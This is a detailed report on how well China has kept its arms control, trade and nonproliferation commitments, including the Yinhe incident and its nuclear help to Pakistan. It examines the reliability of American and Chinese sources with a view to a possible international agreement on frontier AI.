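# China's record of compliance with arms control, trade and technology agreements

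## Kinds of commitment and degrees of compliance

Since the 1980s China has joined most of the major treaties on weapons and trade. It has also made less formal promises, many of them to the United States, about missile exports, nuclear testing, cyber theft and the South China Sea. Governments and scholars have argued for decades over how well it has kept these commitments. The argument now has a practical use because some researchers and officials want an international agreement to limit or monitor the development of the most capable AI systems (a frontier AI agreement), and such an agreement would do little without China.

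Several American analysts think China's record makes an AI arms control agreement unsafe. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They reason that American law holds the United States to a treaty it has accepted, while the Chinese Communist Party can ensure that nobody in China obeys it, so the treaty constrains only the United States. Their main evidence is trade, where they say China has taken the benefits of agreements and used its national power to block enforcement. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, reaches a similar view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "poor" and thinks it unlikely to abide by an AI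 deal, but he does not discuss specific cases.

Nancy Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, is more favourable, finding that China has practised more strategic restraint "than it often gets credit for". She attributes much of the dispute to a difference in method. China has emphasised declarations of intent and rules of behaviour, while the United States has emphasised numerical limits and detailed verification (the inspections, declarations and technical monitoring by which others check compliance). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs goes further than Gallagher, stating that China "has strictly observed its obligations" under the treaty banning biological weapons.

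These writers are not all discussing the same thing. Dodge and Hochberg are concerned with trade law. McGuire complains partly that China refuses to negotiate limits at all, but a state that declines to sign an agreement has not broken one. Gallagher writes about restraint. No treaty caps the number of China's nuclear weapons, so the small arsenal she described in 2019 reflected policy rather than compliance, and the large expansion since then does not breach any agreed ceiling. Judging the record requires knowing what China promised and in what form, what would count as keeping the promise, and whose conduct to look at.

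### Four kinds of commitment

A ratified treaty is the most binding kind of commitment. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, obliges the parties to any treaty in force to perform it in good faith and forbids them to use domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. China's clearest example is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The CWC bans a whole category of weapons, requires their destruction, and gives a standing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the right to inspect. China ratified it in 1997 and declared that it had once run a small offensive programme. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports more than 300 OPCW inspections in China since then.

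A treaty can be binding without being enforceable. Most treaties have no court, or have one that a state can decline to appear before. The European Parliament's *China's compliance with selected fields of international law* (2021) treats the World Trade Organization (WTO) and China's trade and investment agreements as an exception in China's practice, because arbitration is so central to those systems that members cannot avoid it.

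A state that signs a treaty without ratifying it has far fewer obligations than a party. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996 but has never ratified it. Nor has the United States, and the treaty is not in force. China is therefore not bound by all of the treaty's obligations, and no one can yet demand an on-site inspection under it. China's Article 18 duty would most obviously rule out a nuclear test explosion, though whether that includes a very small one is debatable.

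Political commitments, promises between governments or leaders that are not legally binding, make up a large part of China's record. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even McGuire calls this "a sensible and important step". If either side broke the promise, the other could protest, retaliate or refuse the next deal, but it would have no legal claim. Such promises appeal to both governments because leaders can make them quickly without asking a legislature, though their successors can drop them about as quickly.

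The line between a treaty and a political commitment is less sharp than the names suggest. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, regardless of what the two foreign ministers thought they were signing. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, is still working on how to distinguish the two. Its special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, proposed six draft conclusions (International Law Commission, 2025), and in June 2026 Fife (2026) introduced five that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted.

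A unilateral statement of intent has no counterparty, but it can sometimes bind the state that makes it. The International Law Commission's guiding principles (2006) provide that public declarations "manifesting the will to be bound" may create legal obligations, and that other states may then rely on them. In the standard precedent, the International Court of Justice in 1974 held France to its public announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the principles also require clear and specific terms, and they resolve doubts about scope in favour of the state that spoke. At the White House in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. That wording falls well short of an undertaking. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which it has repeated since its first test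 in 1964, comes much closer to one, so the two statements should be treated differently even though both were unilateral.

Some of China's export promises don't fit neatly into these categories. China has pledged to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal set of export rules, without being a member. It does belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports, but those rules are not a treaty either. Both commitments are political, but they refer to long, technical texts, which makes a breach easier to identify than a breach of a vague joint statement.

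### What counts as compliance

Compliance means conduct that matches what a commitment requires, whatever the motive. A state that stops selling missiles because it fears sanctions complies just as fully as one that has come to think the sales wrong. (Why China complies when it does is a separate dispute, between those who think institutions have changed what its officials want and those who see calculation.)

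Implementation means the domestic laws, agencies and orders by which a state carries out a commitment. China has put many of these in place. Article 70 of its National Defense Law affirms a duty to observe the treaties it has joined, and its export control rules require approval from the State Council and the Central Military Commission for exports of military items and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses), as the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* describes. The foreign ministry publishes official accounts of implementation, such as the *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). These accounts are evidence about laws and offices, but they do not establish whether anyone applied the law to a particular shipment.

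Effectiveness refers to whether the problem shrank. The 2015 pledge between Xi and President Obama on cyber theft covered stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage, but not spying on governments. China could have fully honoured that pledge while the total number of Chinese intrusions into American networks went up. The increase would have been a fair grievance but not proof of a breach. A problem can also shrink for reasons unrelated to a commitment. Missile sales to a country may stop because the buyer has learned to build its own, rather than because of the seller's promise.

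A government can also follow the wording of a commitment while defeating its purpose. For example, it can repeal a subsidy that a trade panel has condemned and pay out the same money through a state bank. Changing a measure on paper while keeping its effect by other means is called paper compliance. Much of the harsher criticism of China concerns this kind of conduct. The National Interest's *On China Trade Issues, Trust Needs Verification* finds a pattern of "partial compliance, selective interpretation, and strategic delay" in China's dealings with the WTO and in its 2020 trade agreement with the United States. That charge is serious, but it differs from that of an opinion writer in The Washington Times (2025), who calls China "a serial, deliberate and structural violator of international agreements". Robert Williams, writing for Brookings (2020), describes a "flexible and functional approach"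 to international law, by which China profits from the existing order and exploits it without needing to change the letter of most rules. He tentatively adds that the law also shapes how Chinese leaders see their own interests, which would be surprising if China simply ignored it.

The European Parliament's briefing says that accusations of outright breach tend to concern national security and territory, as in Hong Kong and the South China Sea. On human rights and climate, it says, China is typically careful to limit its promises so that it does not formally breach them. A state can achieve a high compliance rate by promising little, so the depth of a commitment, meaning how far it required China to do something it would not have done anyway, matters as much as whether China kept it.

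Five grades cover the range of outcomes:

- Kept: conduct matched the commitment over the whole period, and the evidence includes someone with access or with a motive to find fault.
- Kept on paper: China changed the law or measure at issue, and the effect that others had complained of survived by another route.
- Kept for a time: conduct matched for months or years and then stopped matching, or the commitment ran out before anyone could test it for long.
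- Disputed: the public evidence does not settle what happened, or the parties agree on what happened and read the text differently.
- Broken: conduct departed from the text on any reasonable reading, and the finding does not rest on one accuser's word.

One commitment can receive more than one of these grades. China may have kept thirty of a treaty's forty clauses and broken a few, and a single grade would hide which ones. "Disputed" means that governments disagree about what happened, and it does not imply that China probably broke the commitment. For example, the United States alleges that China carried out a nuclear test in 2020, and China denies it.

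### The state, its provinces and its firms

Companies carried out many of the alleged breaches, and international law has fairly settled rules on when a company's act counts as the state's. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the acts of any state organ are acts of the state. State organs include provincial and city governments, so a province can put China in breach even when it defies Beijing. The conduct of a company, even a state-owned one, counts only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own.

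The weapons treaties mostly prevent a government from escaping responsibility by blaming private exporters. The CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) both require each party to prohibit and prevent forbidden activity by anyone on its territory. A rogue exporter's sales do not automatically put China in breach, but a government that learns of them and does nothing fails in its own duty. The useful evidence is therefore what officials knew and what they did next. A claim of ignorance is weak if a ministry must license the export, and weaker still if the same company keeps making such sales after foreign governments have named it.

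Weak central control is still a real possibility. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, observes that firms and provincial governments often put their economic and strategic goals ahead of the safety aims that Xi has set for AI. Under the ozone treaty, control failed and then recovered. Atmospheric measurements published in 2019 traced much of a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production the treaty had banned, to eastern China. The authorities moved against illegal producers, and emissions fell. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail inside China, points to civil nuclear power as a better model. In that sector, international inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that are technically competent, though not independent of the Party. According to the essay, this arrangement has worked by most accounts.

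### From outsider to member

In the 1970s China was not part of nearly any of these arrangements. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations only in 1971. It had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of chemical and biological weapons in 1952, but it rejected the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a tool of the superpowers and took no part in the world trade system. Most of the change came between 1984 and 2004. When China joined a treaty late, it did so by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

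| Year | Commitment | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty |
| 1984 | Joint Declaration with Britain on Hong Kong (in force 1985) | Treaty |
| 1992 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty |
| 1992 | First written pledge to observe the MTCR's guidelines, widened in 1994 and 2000 | Political commitment |
| 1992 | Memoranda with the United States on intellectual property and market access | Bilateral agreements |
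| 1996 | Pledge not to help nuclear facilities that are closed to international inspectors | Political commitment |
| 1996 | Moratorium on nuclear tests | Unilateral statement |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed, not ratified |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty |
| 2001 | Terms of entry to the World Trade Organization | Treaty |
| 2004 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Membership of an informal group |
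| 2015 | Pledge with the United States against commercial cyber theft | Political commitment |
| 2015 | Statement on the Spratly Islands | Unilateral statement |
| 2020 | Phase One trade agreement with the United States | Bilateral agreement |
| 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| 2026 | Statements with the United States on AI | Political commitments |

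After 2004 the new entries are nearly all bilateral, and most are not legally binding. The AI statements of 2026 continue this pattern. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the two presidents agreed in Beijing in May to launch a dialogue between governments. In September, according to the American account quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, with no means of verification or enforcement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking after a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.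 In the Chinese version, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and that passage does not mention military action. The difference could affect compliance, because an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor higher in the chain of command might violate the American version but not the Chinese one.

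## Who reports on Chinese compliance, and where the reports can err

The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of what their leaders agreed on AI in November 2026, and they disagree far more about China's overall compliance record. Most public accusations against China come from the US government, and most denials come from Chinese ministries. Only a few bodies have the access or authority to check either side's claims.

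### American reports and sanctions notices

The most cited source on weapons is the US State Department's annual Compliance Report, which assesses whether states keep arms control agreements. The latest public edition appears to be *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The report is legally due by 15 April each year, but the department does not seem to have published a 2026 edition.

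The department's arms control bureau writes the report from facts that the intelligence agencies supply, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. Officials also consider diplomatic exchanges, open sources, the results of any agreed inspections and what the accused state has told them. Secret and top secret annexes contain the classified material, which can include whole findings as well as the evidence for them.

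The State Department's terms distinguish findings from suspicions, and legal obligations from political commitments. A "violation" means that the United States has determined that a state acted contrary to a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means that it has reason to suspect a breach but has made no determination, because the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political commitments, the department writes of "adherence" instead of compliance. An "adherence concern" about Chinese nuclear testing is therefore an unproven suspicion about a promise that was never legally binding. Journalists often miss these distinctions. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis 2020) found that, within hours of that year's edition, some news outlets had wrongly reported that the United States had concluded that China carried out secret nuclear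 tests in 2019.

Sanctions notices are shorter and come from several departments. A typical notice names a company, the law it allegedly broke and the penalty, but gives little detail about the conduct. In October 2026, for example, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) rejected the charge. Such a notice is evidence of what the US government was willing to act on, and it accuses a firm rather than the Chinese state.

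Courts seldom examine the evidence behind such decisions, but one did in a related case. According to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), the Pentagon put WuXi AppTec, a large drug research contractor, on its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, saying the firm had indirect ties to state bodies and the Chinese military. WuXi sued three days later, and in August a judge granted a preliminary injunction that forced the Pentagon to remove the firm from the list. The injunction was not a final ruling, and the Pentagon may list WuXi again.

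A 2000 law requires the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to report every year on whether China is keeping its WTO commitments. USTR gathers comments from companies and trade associations, which have more reason to write when something has gone wrong. It also negotiates with China and brings WTO cases against it, so it is a party to many of the disputes it describes. Still, USTR also criticises governments that are not US rivals. National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR’s 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) records that USTR's 2026 review of intellectual property protection added the European Union to its Watch List and moved Argentina and Mexico to a milder category because they had improved their policies.

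Private security firms supply much of the public evidence on hacking. They examine the networks of hacked clients and compare the malicious code, the servers and the hackers' working hours with those in earlier cases. In 2013 the American firm Mandiant used such methods to trace a long series of thefts to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. But these firms see only part of the problem, and they sell protection against the threats they describe.

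### Inspectors, trade panels and Chinese official accounts

Unlike these American sources, international inspectors have a legal right to enter some Chinese facilities. Their work starts from what China declares. Under Article VI of the CWC, each party must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) tracks these filings. An inspection can confirm that a declared plant makes what its owner reports, but it reveals little about a plant that nobody declared. The inspectorates also depend on member states for money. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, writes that the reported limits affect two leading agencies, although the State Department has described them as advancing American security.

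WTO panels hear both governments, test the evidence and publish their reasons. Their rulings are the best evidence on China's trade commitments, but they cover only measures that another member chose to challenge. Governments tend to bring cases they expect to win, so the share of cases China loses does not measure how often it breaks the rules.

China's own accounts consist mainly of white papers, ministry statements and filings to treaty bodies. They are most useful on the laws China has passed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates the country's export controls on dual-use biological agents to December 2002 and a revision of the control list to July 2006, and anyone who reads Chinese can check those dates. Claims about conduct are harder to check. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, China (2026) cited its November 2025 arms control white paper as demonstrating a "firm commitment"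 to peace, but the white paper is itself a declaration by the Chinese government and so is not independent evidence of that commitment.

### The Yinhe incident

In the summer of 1993 American officials believed, and the United States publicly alleged, that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The accusation turned out to be wrong. The chemicals named were thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence had looked good, as an American diplomat recalled in ADST's oral history *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that Singapore's customs service had supplied a manifest listing the container. When the US ambassador protested, Chinese officials denied that the chemicals were on board, then checked and denied it again. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to members of the US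 Congress and that China offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai.

American ships and aircraft tracked the Yinhe, which spent more than three weeks in international waters while the governments argued. They agreed to an inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam under Saudi direction, which the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) called "novel and complex". Chinese and Saudi inspectors went through all 600 containers while American observers watched. On 4 September the State Department conceded that the inspection had found no evidence of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China demanded an apology, and Washington called the affair "unfortunate".

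It is still unclear how the United States got this wrong. Some American officials suggested that the crew had unloaded the chemicals earlier or thrown them overboard. The shipping line's directors called that "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*, and claimed US$12.93 million in damages. The close American surveillance of the ship also makes the dumping theory less plausible. James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, suspected a deception and said Washington "fell right into their trap".

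Hua Di, a former senior engineer in China's missile programme, gave a different explanation, according to the Stanford University News Service. He said sources in China had told him the chemicals were on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs had stopped their export. By his account, Beijing learned of the planned shipment only by intercepting an American agent's report. If he was right, American intelligence was correct that the shipment had been planned but wrong that the chemicals were aboard, and China had enforced its own policy. Hua did not name his sources, however, and nobody has publicly confirmed his account.

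Chinese commentators have used the incident ever since as an example of American bullying and bad intelligence. An early article in the South China Morning Post argued that "ungrounded information" from the intelligence services had disgraced the United States. Chinese accounts also say that the ship lost its GPS signal during the standoff, and often cite this as a reason China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. The incident justifies asking for evidence when Washington makes an accusation, but it is a much weaker reply to later accusations about other shipments, because those rest on different evidence.

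### Conduct that came to light late

The United States had been wrong about the Yinhe, but Chinese chemicals were reaching Iran by other routes. In the mid-1990s the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* listed people and front companies that Washington had sanctioned for supplying Iran with Chinese precursors. It also suggested that embarrassment over the ship had made the US government "shy about confronting China without conclusive evidence", so a false alarm can make officials slower to report a real breach.

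Some conduct stayed hidden for much longer. Evidence that appeared to confirm China's early help to Pakistan's bomb programme emerged only around 2004, when Libya gave up its own nuclear weapons effort and handed over warhead drawings with Chinese text on them. China is thought to have passed the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, before joining the NPT. Illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China went on for several years before scientists traced it.

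Inspectors exposed the mistake about the Yinhe within weeks because the accusation named one ship and China let them open the containers. Outsiders have rarely been able to test an accusation this directly, so nobody knows how often American accusations are false. It is also unknown how many violations have gone undetected.

### Secret evidence and changing wording

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the report's 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The State Department wrote that it "cannot rule out" activity inconsistent with China's nuclear testing moratorium, and put the details in a classified annex. Analysts using open sources had seen nothing alarming. The Federation suspected that the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving arms control agreements.

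The same edition also accused China of blocking data from stations that an international organisation had set up there to detect nuclear tests. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, quotes a less alarming explanation from that organisation. Transmission had stopped in 2018 after the stations completed certification, and it resumed in August 2019 once the organisation and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts. Readers needed to know this to judge the charge, although it doesn't prove that China acted innocently throughout the negotiations.

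The main defence of secrecy is that publishing evidence can expose its source. In the Yinhe case, for example, releasing the manifest would have exposed Singapore's customs service. This risk is a good reason to withhold evidence, but it does not make an unsupported claim more convincing to readers who cannot see the annex. The State Department says it publishes as much as it can at the unclassified level. Officials can sometimes release technical data at less risk. In February 2026 they published seismic details of the nuclear test they say China carried out in 2020, so outside experts could examine them.

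Hawkish analysts have also complained about the report. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand a more thorough analysis.

The wording on China has changed from edition to edition, even within a single administration. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) notes that the chapter on biological weapons covered only Russia in 2018 but added concerns about China in 2019. The State Department had first reported such concerns in 1993, so China's absence in 2018 did not mean that Washington had cleared it.

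In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. By 2020 the wording had changed to "cannot rule out". The unclassified edition published in April 2025, under the second Trump administration but covering Biden's last full year, identified no new issues and repeated a general concern about Chinese secrecy. Ten months later a senior official said that China had conducted a test in June 2020. The information may have been in a classified annex, so its absence from the unclassified edition does not show that the claim was invented. But outsiders cannot tell whether new intelligence, a decision to declassify or a change of policy explains the firmer language.

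### Rival reports and missing evidence

Since 2023, MOFCOM has published an annual report on American compliance with WTO rules, a counterpart to USTR's report. In the latest edition, released in October 2025, it accuses the United States of trade bullying, double standards on industrial policy and starting a global trade war through "reciprocal tariffs" (MOFCOM 2025). A rival's accusations can be correct, and in 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. That ruling is better evidence than MOFCOM's report because the panel heard both sides. Both governments judge their own records more favorably. The State Department found the United States in compliance with all its arms control obligations in 2024, much as China's foreign ministry describes China's own record.

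Foreign governments' reports are also biased because they rarely record compliance, such as a Chinese exporter refusing an illegal order or an official blocking a shipment. In the 2025 Compliance Report, the NPT chapter assesses Burma, North Korea, Iran and Syria but not China, and the chapter on missile exports assesses no country. China's absence could mean that it was complying, that Washington lacked evidence, or that the evidence was classified. China's secrecy also makes its compliance harder to judge, because a government that keeps inspectors away from a military site may be hiding a violation or protecting lawful secrets.

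Chinese-language sources could fill some of these gaps, since procurement notices, court judgments, company filings and technical journals often contain details that officials did not write for a foreign audience. Much of the English-language debate makes little use of them, and access has become harder. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, restricted what many foreign subscribers could read.

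Three rules help in weighing a claim about Chinese compliance:

1. Go back to the original wording and compare it with the commitment. A "concern" leaves the question open, and a "violation" is one government's conclusion.
2. Look for confirmation from someone who had access or who had no stake in the accusation. Two American agencies relying on the same intelligence count as one source, and a Chinese ministry repeating its denial adds nothing to the first denial.
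3. Ask what the same source would have reported if the opposite were true. China would probably deny a secret nuclear test whether or not it had carried one out, so the denial alone is weak evidence. Its agreement to a search of the Yinhe was much stronger evidence, because the chemicals would have been found if they had been on board.

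## Nuclear help to Pakistan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Helping Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme is probably the most serious proliferation charge against China. Whether the help broke a commitment depends largely on when it was given, since a transfer that broke no treaty in 1982 would have been a serious breach ten years later. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in 1984, the NPT in 1992 and the NSG in 2004, and it made separate promises to the United States between those dates.

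### Help before China joined the treaty

The fullest account comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and later sold its technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, by Smith and Warrick, draws on papers by Khan and reports that a Pakistani military plane left Urumqi in western China in 1982 carrying enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. According to Rediff (2009), Khan put the amount at 50 kilograms and wrote that China also supplied drawings of a weapon. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2011) adds 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Khan said China received in return centrifuge technology that he had acquired in Europe.

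Khan is an imperfect witness because he had confessed on television in 2004 to selling nuclear secrets and had an interest in showing that governments had approved his dealings. Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009) reports that Pakistan's foreign ministry called the story "baseless". China had already denied the uranium transfer when American officials raised it in private, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009).

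But other evidence that does not depend on Khan's word supports the same conclusion. The National Security Archive (2004), a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, published a December 1982 cable from Arthur Hummel, the US ambassador in Beijing. He reported that Chinese officials refused to give an "unequivocal answer" that they were not helping Pakistan build a bomb. By June 1983 State Department analysts had concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a weapon, and possibly design the weapon. The Chinese warhead drawings that Libya later gave up fit that conclusion. According to press reports that Kan cites, they showed a compact bomb that China had tested in 1966.

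The drawings are the best evidence because they are physical objects that a third country handed over. They show that a Chinese design reached Khan's customers, but not who in China released it or who ordered the release. In 2004 the National Security Archive still called the extent of official Chinese help "conjectural" and noted that China's foreign ministry had announced an investigation.

If Khan's account is right, China gave Pakistan most of what it needed for a bomb without breaking any treaty it had joined, because it was not yet in the NPT or the IAEA. A 1983 US intelligence estimate, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), found that China had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981, mainly to earn hard currency. China can still be faulted for its assurances in this period, since its diplomats were privately telling Washington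 that it had not helped, and would not help, any country develop nuclear weapons.

### From rejection to accession

China at first objected that the NPT let the great powers keep their arsenals while denying other countries the means to defend themselves, and Chinese officials still called the treaty "discriminatory" in 1986. But by then China wanted American reactor technology, and Congress would not allow sales to a country that was spreading nuclear weapons.

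In January 1984, the month China joined the IAEA, Premier Zhao Ziyang gave a public assurance in a toast at the White House: "We do not engage in nuclear proliferation ourselves." He added that China did not help others develop nuclear weapons. American officials noticed that he had used the present tense. Chinese officials agreed in private that the assurance also covered future conduct, but according to the National Security Archive, the Reagan administration never got that in writing. China also began to require IAEA safeguards on its nuclear exports. These safeguards are inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use.

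Zhao's toast was a political commitment, and several later reports suggest that China broke it. In 1989 the State Department was still citing reports of Chinese aid to the Pakistani bomb, and a Chinese diplomat again denied them. Two former American bomb designers have claimed that China tested a weapon for Pakistan in 1990, but there is little public evidence for this. Without firmer evidence, China's compliance with Zhao's promise is best classed as disputed.

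China acceded to the NPT on 9 March 1992 as one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises. (The treaty's disarmament article also applies to it, but has little bearing on exports.) Two articles govern what it may send to others:

- Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "in any way" to assist a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
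- Article III, paragraph 2, forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards.

Pakistan never joined the treaty, but it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. After China joined in March 1992, it therefore could not legally sell Pakistan equipment for making nuclear weapons. It could still sell Pakistan a power reactor, provided that the IAEA could inspect the plant and its fuel.

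The treaty gives inspectors no way to check whether a nuclear-weapon state is complying with Article I. China accepts safeguards on its civil reactors voluntarily, and no international body audits its exports. Evidence of a breach has to come from intelligence agencies, defectors or the buyer. A State Department briefing paper from about December 1992 referred to China's "continuing activities with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programs", which would have violated Article I within months of China's accession. The released version is heavily censored, so readers cannot tell what the activities were.

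### The ring magnets affair

The first publicly detailed case after China joined the treaty was a sale of ring magnets to Pakistan. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride very fast in a tall cylinder, and in some designs a ring-shaped magnet steadies the top of the cylinder without touching it. The State Department later confirmed that between late 1994 and mid-1995 a Chinese entity sent Pakistan a large number of these magnets for its enrichment programme. Press reports put the number at 5,000 and the price at only $70,000. The China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), sold them to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, which was not under safeguards.

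The Washington Times revealed the sale on 5 February 1996. Bill Gertz, who broke the story and was a harsh critic of the Clinton administration, later wrote for the Hoover Institution that American eavesdroppers had intercepted evidence of a deal in December 1994 for custom-made magnets. American law required sanctions if the Chinese government had wilfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme. Secretary of State Warren Christopher got the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to suspend new deals with China for a month while officials argued over the evidence. The CIA director, John Deutch, thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative replied that there was no solid proof. Boeing and Westinghouse had business in China at stake.

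The two governments settled the matter in May. China said its central authorities had not known about the transfer, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996). It also said that they would not normally regulate a $70,000 order and that ring magnets were not specifically on the nuclear suppliers' control list. McCurry, the White House spokesman, said the United States had nothing to contradict the claim of ignorance. On 11 May China's foreign ministry said that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* compared the arrangement to a consent decree, in which a defendant promises to stop doing something without admitting to having done it. When asked what the United States had given in return, McCurry said "we gave nothing", although the administration had just decided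 against sanctions.

That decision answered a narrow question in American law about what China's central government knew, and it did not clear China under the NPT. Einhorn (1997), then the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for nonproliferation, told the Senate in *Statement of Robert J. Einhorn* that there was an "insufficient basis" to find that the central authorities knew of the sale in advance or approved it. He also said that many Chinese manufacturers, even state-owned ones, exported dual-use goods without asking Beijing. That makes it plausible that Beijing did not know of the sale, but Einhorn thought that deliberate government decisions probably explained China's support for Pakistan's bomb programme "in the 1980s and even beyond".

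China probably breached the NPT by selling the magnets, but the public evidence does not prove it because nobody has shown who approved the order. The sale is hard to reconcile with the treaty. The magnets were custom-built for a plant that made bomb fuel, and Article I bans assistance "in any way", whether or not the item is on a list. It is less clear whether the sale was an act of the Chinese state. State ownership of the seller, CNNC, is not enough to establish that. But CNNC had been the nuclear ministry until 1988 and was selling to Pakistan's best-known weapons laboratory, which strengthens the case for state responsibility.

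### Conduct after the May 1996 pledge

The new pledge was clearer than the treaty in that it depended on whether the recipient facility was under safeguards, so China could no longer defend a sale by citing the buyer's stated purpose. John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said at a press conference in Beijing that China had confirmed the pledge covered ring magnets.

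China's pledge of 11 May 1996 was in question within five months. In October the Washington Times reported a CIA finding that the same Chinese firm had sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment to unsafeguarded facilities in Pakistan. Such furnaces can melt and mould uranium or plutonium. According to press accounts that Kan summarises, the CIA thought senior officials had probably approved the deal and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the final destination. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, quoted the State Department as saying that it did "not conclude that China has violated" the pledge. The department did not say publicly whether the deal predated 11 May, and the National Security Archive found it unclear whether the firm had completed its transactions. Any delivery after that date would have been assistance after the pledge, even if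 the sale had been agreed earlier.

China then built the export control system it had lacked. Premier Li Peng issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997, and in October China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of NPT members that agrees on which exports require safeguards under Article III. In June 1998, new rules extended state control to dual-use nuclear goods, the kind of goods that Chinese firms had been exporting without asking Beijing. In a joint statement of October 1997, reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *China*, both presidents repeated the commitment on unsafeguarded facilities and extended it to nuclear explosive programmes.

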